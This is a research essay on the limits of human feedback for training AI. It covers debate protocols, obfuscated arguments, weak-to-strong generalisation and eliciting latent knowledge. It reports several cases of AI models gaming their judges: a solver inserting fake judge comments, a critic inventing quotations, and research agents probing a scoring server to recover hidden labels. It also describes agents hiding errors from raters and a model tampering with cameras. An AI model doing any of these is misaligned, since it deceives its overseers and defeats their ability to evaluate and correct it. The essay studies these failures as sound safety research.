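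In this experiment, however, the debaters differed from the judges mainly in having read the story. They could also quote from it, and a program marked each quotation that matched the text. Khan and colleagues acknowledged that without this program, a debater with the wrong answer could have made up a different story. The result mostly shows that debate is good at conveying facts to those who lack them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that the advantage shrank in experiments where judges could see the text.

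*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) studied debate without a hidden text. Its five experiments tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or merely supported early research. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a short debate written by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the participants began with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

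Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while the consultancy group showed no real change, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement after debate is encouraging, but the debate group had more room to improve because it started below the 50% that guessing would give. Neither group ended up accurate enough to be reliable judges.

Combining several people's answers improved accuracy. When Carro and colleagues weighted votes by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after them. Letting people discuss a debate after reading it did not improve accuracy further. Judgements made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they were only about a quarter of the total. A developer might still choose to discard the rest, because a smaller set of ratings with fewer mistakes can be more useful than a large set that is barely better than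 chance.

### Training a model against its critic

RLHF needs scores for far more outputs than people could judge by following debates, so most developers who train with debate will need an AI judge. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped some AI judges but not others. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

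Elasky and colleagues had weaker judges assess stronger models' solutions to programming problems and logic puzzles. A critic told the judge whether it agreed with each solution and why. In three of five pairings, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong ones. In these pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objection instead of checking it. A single critique provided almost all the benefit, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference.

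Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the finding suggests a test that a developer could run before relying on debate. The funder could take old proposals with known results and check whether the critic identifies the failures better than the reviewers do. Without known results, the funder would not know whether to trust the critic.

These studies used debate only to judge finished answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used it at Google DeepMind to train a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions. A smaller model read each solution and its critique and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six votes were in favour, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to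 measure the results.

When they trained the solver without a critic, it soon learned to exploit the judge by inserting comments made to look as if they came from the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about nine in ten of its solutions contained such comments. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, the same pattern of over-optimisation that Stiennon and colleagues had seen with summaries. Training with a critic largely prevented this. Accuracy reached 74.7%, compared with a peak of 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% with verifiable rewards, and it stayed near its peak instead of collapsing.

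That stability is worth more than the extra two points, because the funder could not tell when to stop training on research proposals. But accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training, below the level reached with verifiable rewards, and Kenton and colleagues do not know why.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also left less room to explain a subtle mistake. When they weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it voted, the critic invented quotations from the solutions it was criticising, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply offset much of the damage, so rebuttals may matter more in training than Elasky and colleagues found they did in judging finished answers.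 Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge during training unless developers restrict them.

They also tried showing the judge two solutions side by side, as RLHF usually does with human raters. The model learned to exploit this judge even faster than a judge that saw only one, because the judge chose partly for reasons other than correctness.

All of this evidence comes from mathematics, where a critic can point to a wrong line and the judge can work through it again. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but unsound arguments to be harder to recognise in tasks with no definite answer, and they propose testing such tasks next.

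### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Debate is vulnerable to what Barnes and Christiano called obfuscated arguments, even when both the judge and the honest debater are competent. They described the problem in *Debate update* in 2020, after running debates about physics problems with human debaters and judges. They had already dealt with several simpler tricks. For example, to stop debaters from changing what an ambiguous statement meant, they let the opponent question a copy of the debater that had not seen how the debate continued. But they found no remedy for obfuscated arguments.

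Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A quick test shows that it is not prime, so it must have smaller factors, but nobody knows an efficient way to find them. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, and splits this into two claims, that there is no factor below some number X and that there is none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these is false but cannot tell which. The dishonest debater splits whichever claim the honest one challenges, and keeps doing so. The judge finally checks one small range, almost certainly finds no factor in it, and decides for the dishonest debater.

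Barnes and Christiano found that they could construct similar arguments for all the physics questions they studied, so a judge who learned to distrust this one might still be misled by others. The debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then supports that claim in the same way. If the answer is wrong and the claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about one in a thousand. The argument therefore almost certainly contains a false step, but the debater who built it does not know where.

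The judge cannot solve this by rejecting every long argument, because honest arguments can also be long. In the honest examples Barnes and Christiano worked through, a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a small step to decide correctly. They also pointed out that experts can be justifiably confident about many things they could not prove to a layperson step by step. The investors at Bridgewater, for example, recognised a relevant article but could not explain how. A debate about their choice would have to replace their experience with a chain of reasons they had never used.

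### Making the debaters bet on each step

Prover-estimator debate, the protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose, changes what the honest debater has to do. One debater, the prover, still divides a claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, no longer has to find the false one and instead gives probabilities for all of them. The prover then picks a smaller claim and bets that its probability is too high or too low. The debate continues with that claim until a person judges the last one. In the final round, the prover's reward is

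$$a\,(o-\hat p)$$

where $\hat p$ is the estimator's probability that the claim is true, $o$ is 1 if the person finds it true and 0 if not, and $a$ is the bet, which is 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten smaller claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. In the older kind of debate, the honest side would have to challenge one at random and lose nine times out of ten. In the newer kind, the estimator gives each claim a probability of 0.9. If the prover bets that one of these probabilities is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, so on average it gains nothing. The prover is left with only an opening reward, which on average is larger the more often its original answers are right.

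Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an estimator can match the prover in this way without needing much more computation, provided each claim divides into only a few smaller ones. An honest prover can also win, but only with a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion does not change much when there are small errors in the evidence. They measure stability with a number $\rho$. If each piece of evidence has a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes is at most $\rho\varepsilon$. When two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies support it has a $\rho$ of 4, so a 2% chance of error in each study gives the conclusion at most an 8% chance of changing. An argument that needs all 20 of its steps to hold has a $\rho$ of 20, so the same 2% chance of error in each step could raise that figure to 40%.

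The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are true, because it cannot distinguish them from obfuscated ones. This is sensible if accepting a false claim would be dangerous, but it would hurt the research funder. The case for the unusual proposal B may depend on a new theory, a new instrument and a new way of reading the data all being right, while A can draw on many earlier studies. The protocol would favour A for the same reason that cautious reviewers do.

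The first version of the theory's main theorem defined stability incorrectly. Three later co-authors found the error and corrected it in a revision of July 2026. It is not yet known how often real debaters can find stable arguments for what they know.

### Leike's optimism and two objections

By January 2026, Leike was more optimistic about alignment than he had ever been, and he argued in *Alignment is not solved* that the problem looked increasingly solvable. Anthropic tests its models by having one model try to provoke another into bad behaviour, such as harming people to avoid a shutdown, while a third judges what happened. On this measure, which he called very imperfect but the best available, Claude Opus 4.5 of November 2025 did much better than the models from May of that year. Fairly simple changes to training were enough to produce the improvement. He also argued that people need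 only build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to continue the work, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. He thought they could check such a model because its research is in their own field.

His evidence comes from models whose work people can still read, as he acknowledged. He described current alignment work as "on easy mode" and said the hard, unsolved part comes when people no longer understand what models do. He also reported that his team had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although its scalable oversight research had focused on them for much of 2025. His best guess was that the fuzzy tasks his team had labels for do not benefit from reasoning, so help with reasoning makes little difference. He suggested that if models lacked research judgement, they could try many ideas, keep the interesting results and repeat the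 experiments. That could work for experiments that take an afternoon, but not for three-year projects, because a funder cannot run a hundred of them to find the best one.

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (including Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent the debate method) doubt that existing methods will be enough for such tasks. They also expect simpler aids, such as better training for judges or structured group methods like Delphi, to fall short.

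Bowkis and colleagues argue first that dividing a hard question often leaves hard questions among the parts. To decide whether a new model is safe, someone may have to judge how much they can infer about it from an experiment on a different, deliberately flawed model. Experts could disagree about that as much as about the original question, and a wrong answer could invalidate the whole assessment. The same problem arises in the battery debate once the temperatures turn out to be correct, because the funder then has to decide how much it can infer about a factory's output from a pilot study with 80 batteries. Bowkis and colleagues accept that dividing the question still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole. Nobody knows how often this is true of research.

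Their second objection concerns combining the answers. Suppose five studies support proposal B, and each result is three times as likely if the idea behind B is right as if it is wrong. Starting from even odds, five independent studies would make the idea 99.6% likely to be right. But if all five used the same faulty instrument and would have agreed regardless, they count as one study, and the figure is 75%. A judge could assess each study correctly and still be far too confident about the proposal. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods handle this poorly, since debate, for instance, usually treats a claim as a deduction from its parts. Prover-estimator debate partly addresses this, because the estimator can give probabilities for combinations of claims and so account for links between them, but it can't account for a shared fault that neither debater suspects.

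Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing assisted judgement on finished research whose results came out after the model's training data ended, so that the model cannot remember them. Non-experts would work on the research problems with help from AI, and the researchers would compare their conclusions with what is now known. The funder could do the same with proposals from a few years ago. If reviewers helped by a critic or a debate picked the successful projects more often than equally qualified reviewers without that help, the funder would have a reason to train on the assisted reviewers' ratings.

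## The view that skill will carry over from tasks that can be checked

Some researchers think developers can largely do without the human judgements that better raters, critiques and debates are meant to improve. A model that has fixed thousands of programs and run thousands of small experiments, with feedback on whether each attempt succeeded, may have learned to plan, notice mistakes and drop ideas that aren't working. If those skills transfer to other work, the model could write the funder a good research proposal even though nobody had scored its proposals before.

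### Broad training and learning on the job

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, bases his argument on the history of language models. In the February 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he recalled that OpenAI's GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and could do things nobody had trained it to do. Given a list of house sizes and prices, it could continue the pattern, though not very well. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to follow the same course as developers move from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. He said the purpose of these tasks is to produce general ability, not to cover every skill a model might need.

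He said there was already "substantial generalization" from tasks that can be checked to tasks that can't. But his one basic doubt was about tasks that can't be checked, and his examples were planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR, and writing a novel.

Greenblatt gave a more detailed account on the Dwarkesh Podcast in August. Much of AI research, he said, can be divided into small tasks with a clear score, such as training a tiny language model to reach a given accuracy faster. He expected the transfer of skill from these tasks to full-scale AI research to be "pretty good, but not amazing". He thought models could learn other jobs by doing them. Developers would train a model in many environments where it starts with little knowledge and limited resources and must use feedback to work out what to do. It could then join the chipmaker TSMC without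 knowing the job and learn it there.

Greenblatt saw an early form of this in programming. He estimated that a current model can understand a large code base after an hour about as well as a person does after a few weeks, though not as well as someone who has worked on it for two years. Patel doubted this would extend to work like diplomacy, arguing that a bright graduate put in charge of negotiations with Iran would not know what to do. Greenblatt replied that a fast learner with time to practise and talk to people would do quite well, because most fields are fairly shallow.

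Learning on the job also requires feedback from the job. An engineer who changes a manufacturing step can measure the result, but someone who selects three-year research projects, one round at a time, sees the results of only about ten rounds in a thirty-year career. When Patel asked which part of AI research was hardest to check, Greenblatt named a similar case, decisions about very large experiments that a company can run only a few times.

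### How far skills transfer in experiments

Recent experiments do show skill carrying over between checkable tasks. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained an open-weight coding model on 1,700 programming tasks written by experts, and its scores rose on all six outside benchmarks they tried. In one of these, the model must build complete software systems that could take an expert up to 400 hours, far larger than anything in the training set. It completed 5 of the 20 systems, up from 1 before training.

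The researchers, who work for the data company Surge AI, also compared the model's attempts before and after training. On one benchmark, the untrained model's typical failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. The model had, for instance, forgotten a requirement or tested only the cases its code already handled. The trained model avoided these mistakes on the tasks it newly solved. Mehta and colleagues concluded that the training had taught it "a way of finishing work", since it already had most of the knowledge it needed. A habit of covering every requirement would help with research proposals too. But automatic checks scored all these benchmarks, so the study does not show whether the model also became better at choosing what to work on.

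In *The Generalization Spectrum*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly the benefit of training fades. They trained a small model on 64 programming contest problems and tested it on problems that were less and less like them.

| Test problems | Gain in success rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The same 64 problems | 55 |
| The same problems, solved in another programming language | 48 |
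| The same problems, told through a different story | 21 |
| Different problems of the same type | 10 |
| Recent problems chosen without regard to type | 15 |

More than half of the gain disappeared when only the story changed, so much of what the model learned depended on the original wording. But training on 64 problems still raised its success rate on the last group from 22% to 37%. A model trained to imitate written solutions made no gain on that group, even when it had mastered the original problems about as well as a model trained with reinforcement learning. This supports Amodei's and Greenblatt's reliance on reinforcement learning, although every test was a contest problem.

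Skill can also carry over better in one direction than the other. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained models in one of four fields (mathematics, code, database queries or general reasoning) and calculated a guaranteed minimum accuracy for each model in the other three. This minimum rose in nine of the twelve combinations. General reasoning benefited from training in every other field, but mathematics gained little from the others and sometimes got worse. Even if training on code improves a model in another field, a funder therefore can't assume that the model will be good at assessing proposals.

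### Learning from a weaker supervisor

A model might learn good judgement from checkable tasks and still not use it when asked to compare proposals. Someone has to train it to say which is better, and the only available labels may come from reviewers who often get this wrong. Weak-to-strong generalisation is when a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels becomes more accurate than the supervisor.

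Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI by using a small model in place of the human supervisor. They first trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a large model, the student, on those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to find its ceiling, the best it could be expected to do. Their measure of success was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

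$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}$$

Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75%, and the ceiling is 90%. The student has gained 15 of a possible 30 points, so the PGR is 0.5. A student that only matched its supervisor would score 0, and one that reached the ceiling would score 1.

Burns and colleagues argue that a student can do better than the labels it learns from because a strong model has already learned many tasks in its earlier training, so the labels only have to show it which one to do. If most labels fit what the model has already learned about sound proposals, it may rely on that instead of learning each of the supervisor's mistakes. This is less likely when the mistakes follow a simple pattern. For example, if reviewers consistently overrate confident prose, the model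 can learn to overrate it too. Burns and colleagues found that students copied some of their supervisors' errors and generally did better when the errors were harder to imitate.

On standard language tasks, a model from the GPT-4 family typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was about as capable as GPT-2. For the weakest supervisors and strongest students, adding a training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers raised the share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. On the task closest to RLHF, predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. The researchers concluded that RLHF would probably work poorly for superhuman models without further advances.

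They also warned that the experiment might be easier than the real problem. The large model had been trained on a lot of human writing, including good answers to similar tasks, but nobody has written superhuman answers to train a future model on. A future model will also probably know human habits of judgement well, so it may copy a reviewer's mistakes more easily than the large model copied the small one's.

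### AI agents work on the problem

By 2026, AI agents were doing this research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to find better ways to train a strong model on a weak model's labels. The agents suggested ideas, ran experiments and shared results on a forum. They could not see the correct answers, but they could send a trained model's predictions to a server as often as they liked and get back the model's performance gap recovered (PGR).

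Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23 on a set of human preferences between chat answers. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. Several of the agents' methods used the strong model to help decide which of the weak model's labels to trust. One method kept only the half of the labels that best matched how the strong model grouped similar examples.

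The methods worked less consistently elsewhere. Anthropic's April 2026 summary, *Automated Alignment Researchers*, reports that the best one reached 0.94 on judging mathematics solutions but only 0.47 on judging code. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics and made the results for code worse. Wen and colleagues tried only one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, and the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspected that they had not drawn out the larger model's knowledge well enough.

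The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and ignored the supervisor. Agents also worked out correct labels by changing a single prediction and checking whether the PGR went up. The researchers detected and disqualified these entries.

Anthropic hopes a method that works in many fields could eventually train models for fuzzier work, such as deciding the scope of a research project. However, the agents improved so quickly because a server could score every attempt within minutes or hours, which no server could do for a new set of three-year proposals.

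### Checking for success without the right answers

Every number in the PGR formula depends on knowing the correct answers. Burns and colleagues acknowledged that these answers would not be available for tasks people cannot evaluate. Newer methods have the same limitation. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses examples with known answers to train a separate function that estimates when a weak teacher's labels can be trusted. It also measures success by comparing the resulting student with one trained on correct labels.

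The funder might use reviewers' verdicts instead, but this can reward the wrong model. Suppose reviewers pick the better of two proposals 60% of the time, and a trained model does so 75% of the time. Even if the model is right whenever the reviewers are, it will disagree with them in 15% of cases. A model that copied the reviewers would always agree with them and so appear better, although it would be right only 60% of the time. The funder couldn't tell from the first model's disagreements whether it had learned more than the reviewers or was making new mistakes.

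Patel put a similar objection to Greenblatt, that developers cannot turn running a successful business into a short training exercise, so they may not know whether training has made a model better at it. Greenblatt suggested leaving some kinds of task out of training, testing the model on them, and giving it unfamiliar real-world work for a few days. If it did well, developers could reasonably expect it to do well over longer periods too. These tests would provide useful evidence, but a few days' work would not show whether a model can choose a research project that will prove worthwhile in three years.

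Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute discuss training a model on a related but easier task in the hope that the skill will transfer. For instance, a model might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests so that it can later design an experiment that reveals whether another model is honest. If the existing tests measure honesty badly, the model may learn only to predict the results of bad tests. They suggest either learning enough about how transfer works to predict it, or getting better at judging the real task, perhaps through debate. The second option would make the hope of transfer depend on the kind of assisted human judgement that transfer was supposed to make unnecessary.

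Bowkis and colleagues' test on finished research is a partial solution here too, especially with older models, because more results have come out since their training data ended. But success in one field may not carry over to another. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tested reward models on a different field from the one they were trained on. Even with correct labels, this lowered accuracy by an average of 5.22 percentage points compared with training on the field being tested. Using a weak supervisor's labels instead lowered it by only another 0.23 to 2.83 points, depending on the method. A funder who tests a model on old battery projects would still have to be careful about trusting it on new genetics work.

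### Is good writing evidence of transfer?

Supporters of this view often point to writing, where models have improved greatly even though no program can check quality. Greenblatt gave essays as an example and said it was hard to name any uncheckable field in which models had not improved a great deal between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Mythos.

Bowkis and colleagues, responding to Amodei's interview, regard models' improvement at writing as weak evidence that skill carries over from tasks that can be checked. People cannot define good writing precisely, but they recognise it well enough to give a reliable training signal. Developers have therefore been able to train models directly on human ratings of similar writing, or on models' criticism of their own work. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this training explains the improvement better than transfer from mathematics and code does. It would not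 produce the same improvement on tasks where people's ratings are unreliable.

The best reply comes from an experiment that separated the two explanations. *Where and What to Reward* trained one model only on competition mathematics, rewarding correct final answers but not the quality of the writing. The model's score still rose from 4.3 to 29.9 on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended requests, and from 26.5 to 64.2 on Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark. Training on chat requests with a reward model instead raised the scores to 61.2 and 79.4. The gain from mathematics training was about 45% as large as the gain from chat training on AlpacaEval 2, and 71% as large on Arena-Hard.

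So some of the improvement in models' answers can come from transfer, and Bowkis and colleagues' explanation is incomplete. But direct training still worked better on both benchmarks, as Bowkis and colleagues would expect. The starting model had not been trained in conversation, so part of the gain may have come from learning to give complete answers. Training on chat also raised the model's score on a standard mathematics test from 71.6 to 79.2, almost as much as training on mathematics, which raised it to 79.8. If both kinds of training mostly bring out abilities the model already has, checkable tasks may not be a special source of general skill.

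The experiment also provides little evidence about tasks that are hard to supervise, because an AI judge scored the answers and people can judge most chat answers well too. A stronger test would be to train a model only on checkable tasks and see whether it became better at picking among research projects whose results are already known.

Even if skill carries over from checkable work to judgement in today's models, it might not in later ones. A reader commenting on *Alignment is not solved* argued that it carries over partly because people have left examples of both, such as proofs together with explanations of them in ordinary language. As models move beyond what people have done, they will have fewer such examples to learn from, and preference ratings will have more influence on how they judge.

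## The view that no general way to elicit good judgement exists

Better raters, debates and transfer all depend on sound human judgement at some point, if only to check that the method worked. According to a fourth view, nobody knows how to get that judgement for some kinds of work.

Elicitation here means any procedure for getting a person to state a judgement, including whom the developer asks, what they ask, what they reward and what help they give. On this view, there is some work for which no known combination of these choices produces judgements that track quality. Spending more to collect more judgements then only gives a more precise measurement of something other than quality. If each reviewer independently has a 45% chance of picking the better of two proposals, a majority of 101 reviewers will pick it only about 16% of the time.

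The claim that no general way to elicit good judgement exists is compatible with particular methods working for particular tasks, as simple comparisons do for summaries. Finding one procedure that worked across many kinds of hard tasks would disprove it. The stronger claim that no such procedure can exist would need a proof. People who doubt RLHF often cite mathematical results that resemble such a proof, so it matters under what conditions those results hold.

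### Separating what people want from the mistakes they make

A reward model learns from people's choices, but a choice reflects both what a person values and how well they judge. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether an observer could ever separate the two. They modelled a person as a reward function, which represents what the person values, and a planner, which turns those values into actions and includes all the person's biases.

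Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that an observer cannot infer a person's reward function from behaviour alone, even after learning what the person would do in every possible situation. Any reward function fits the behaviour if the observer pairs it with a suitable planner, meaning a model of how the person turns rewards into actions. The planner could, for example, ignore the reward function and produce whatever the person does.

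Suppose a reviewer always prefers the conventional proposal A to the unusual proposal B. Four explanations fit equally well:

| What the reviewer values | How the reviewer chooses |
|---|---|
| Reliable results | Correctly |
| Breakthroughs | Mistakes a familiar method for a promising one |
| Failed projects | Always does the opposite of what would serve this aim |
| Nothing | Picks the familiar method out of habit |

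The funder should train a model to write more proposals like A if the first explanation is right, and more like B if the second is.

The last two explanations are absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring the simplest explanation does not exclude them. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that states an explanation. "Values nothing and acts like this" needs little more than a description of the behaviour, and reversing both the values and the planner adds almost nothing to an explanation's length. A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to record the strength of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a full explanation would have to specify the size of this effect and the goods it applied to. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that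 the absurd explanations are about as short as any, given a reasonable programming language. They conjectured that realistic ones are longer and supported this with informal arguments.

They also gave an example from poker. Alice has a very strong hand that loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, but Bob is betting with great confidence. She calls. She may want his money and have worked out the odds, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have taken his confidence as a sign that he will win. An observer could better tell which is true by watching her play a hand in which she knows Bob's cards, but only by assuming that she can get what she wants when she knows them.

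Solving this problem requires such an assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann call it normative, because it concerns what counts as sensible behaviour and observation cannot establish it. They point out that people often agree about one another's irrationality and so must already share some of these assumptions.

RLHF uses the Bradley-Terry formula, which assumes that people are more likely to choose the output they value more and that their mistakes are random. If reviewers share a bias towards familiar methods, the formula counts that bias as part of what they value.

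The theorem is therefore a weak argument for this view. It applies to two-sentence summaries as much as to research proposals, and RLHF works on summaries because its built-in assumption is nearly true there. The funder also wants to pick projects that succeed, which doesn't require knowing the reviewers' hidden preferences, and records of old projects would show how often the reviewers' choices succeeded. The theorem does rule out correcting for a bias by collecting more choices while assuming nothing about the people who made them.

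### Rewarding work that only looks better

Unbiased raters can still reward the wrong behaviour if they see only part of it. Casper and colleagues describe how researchers tried to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, using ratings of flat images. The hand instead learned to move between the object and the raters' viewpoint, because this looked the same in the images as reaching for the object.

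In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what RLHF learns in such cases. In their main example, an AI agent installs a graphics driver and may then try to install a second program. The rater sees only a log, and the agent can let errors appear in it or add a command that hides them. If the agent hides a failure, the log looks as if it had stopped after installing the driver.

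In their model, installing both programs is worth 11 and installing only the driver is worth 1. If the second installation fails, the total drops to −4, or to −5 if the agent hides the failure. Suppose the second installation works half the time, and a rater who sees a log with no message about it thinks a hidden failure and no attempt are equally likely. The rater then values that log at −2, halfway between 1 and −5.

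| | Success | True value of a failure | Failure as the rater sees it | True average | Average as the rater sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors appear in the log | 11 | −4 | −4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Agent hides errors | 11 | −5 | −2 | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Hiding errors is worse for the user but looks better to the rater, so RLHF trains the agent to do it. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) calls the gap between the two averages the evaluation error, which is 1.5 here for hiding errors and zero for showing them. Lang and colleagues call the behaviour deceptive inflation. An agent can find it by trial and error, without intending to deceive. In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, an interview with Filan, one of the researchers compared it to his childhood habit of sweeping dirt under the couch when his parents told him to clean the house.

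More suspicious raters can cause the opposite problem. Suppose the second installation works only one time in ten, and the rater is 90% sure that a log that doesn't mention it hides a failure. The agent should stop after installing the driver, which is worth 1. But the rater would value the resulting log at −4.4, so RLHF favours attempting the second installation in full view, even though that is worth −2.5 on average. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, meaning that the agent does worse work to prove that it isn't hiding anything. As a child, Emmons did this by carrying the broom through the living room while his parents were trying to watch television.

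Lang and colleagues proved that when RLHF favours behaviour other than the best, that behaviour must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, logs that always record the same event in the same way, and raters who follow the Bradley-Terry formula given what they believe. So neither more ratings nor more careful raters who saw the same logs would help.

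A developer who knows what raters believe can sometimes correct for those beliefs. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated raters in four cases where ordinary RLHF had failed, and the corrected method found the best behaviour in three, once by luck. In the fourth, a successful installation left the same log whether or not the agent had been set to hide errors. It was therefore impossible to infer from the ratings how much the rater valued each kind of success, and the method still learned to hide errors. When the ratings contain enough information, a small mistake about the raters' beliefs causes only a small mistake in the learned values.

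Casper and colleagues class missing information as a tractable problem, and for software, showing raters the full log may be enough to fix it. But raters may not have time to read the log of a long series of actions. When they judge a research proposal, the information they lack is how the project will turn out, and no log contains that.

### Knowledge that the model does not report

The funder would depend less on the reviewers if the AI model's output included all the relevant information it had learned. A model trained on thousands of battery papers may have learned that a certain instrument gives unreliable readings, although no reviewer of proposal A has noticed. The problem of getting such information out of a model is called eliciting latent knowledge.

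In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) introduced the problem using the example of a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. A planning program uses the predictions to choose actions whose predicted results look good. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras so that the picture looked fine whatever was really happening. The prediction model may contain information about the tampering that its predicted pictures do not show. The three authors asked how to train the model to report such information.

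The obvious method is to ask the model questions and reward correct answers, but two rules for answering can earn the same reward. The model can answer with its own best guess or with whatever the evaluator will conclude. The two rules give different answers only when the evaluator is wrong, and then the second rule earns more.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned this into two theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. The first applies when the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a pattern the model can learn. A model that does as well as possible under every change of circumstances will then always give the evaluator's answer. For example, if reviewers consistently overrate familiar methods, the fully trained model would answer the question of whether proposal B will succeed by predicting what the reviewers would say.

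The second theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an engineer who correctly labels pieces of code as sound or faulty. A model trained on these labels might learn to recognise faulty code or to predict the engineer's labels. These two models would behave differently only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. Both perform equally well in training, so a method that selects models only by their training performance may produce either.

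This result comes closer than any of the others to the claim that no method can exist, but it has three limits. It covers only training that selects models by their behaviour, so it may not apply to a method that examines a model's internals for signs of what it believes. It also rules out only a guarantee of honesty, so a method that produced an honest model nineteen times out of twenty would not contradict it. Finally, the theorems are about perfectly capable models. Under the first theorem, a model would copy all its reviewers' systematic errors, but the student models in OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments copied only some of their supervisors' errors and became more accurate than the supervisors.

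The real problem may be harder than the theorems suggest in another respect, because Friedl and colleagues assume that the model and the people describe the world with the same variables. *ARC's first technical report*, which announced the Alignment Research Center's 2021 work, described translating between an AI's model of the world and a person's as the core difficulty. If a model predicted battery failures from a pattern that chemists had no concept for, even an honest answer might mean nothing to the funder.

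### When raters want different things

Suppose that the reviewers made no mistakes and knew everything the model knew. They could still disagree about which projects are worth having. With a third proposal, C, three reviewers might rank them like this:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | A | B | C |
| Reviewer 2 | B | C | A |
| Reviewer 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three reviewers prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so no proposal beats both of the others. A reward model fitted to these votes would give all three proposals the same score, since each wins half of its comparisons. It would then predict an even split between A and B, although two-thirds of the reviewers prefer A.

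A different voting rule would not remove the difficulty. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet four conditions that all seem fair. The rule should work for any set of rankings. It should place one option above another if everyone does. Its order for two options should not depend on where people rank a third, and no one person should decide every result. *The Nature of Preferences*, the publisher Manning's summary of a chapter in Lambert's textbook, cites such results as one reason RLHF will never be fully solved.

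Arrow's theorem concerns rankings, so one way around it is to ask how strongly people prefer one option to another. Casper and colleagues give an example that fits the funder. Suppose reviewers always recognise that a proposal like A is worth 1. In 40% of cases they see that a proposal like B is worth 10, but in the other 60% they overlook its value and think it worth nothing. A wins 60% of the time if the funder asks which is better, but B wins if the funder asks for scores, averaging 4 to A's 1. However, people find scores harder to give than comparisons and use the scale inconsistently, so one reviewer's 10 may be another's 6.

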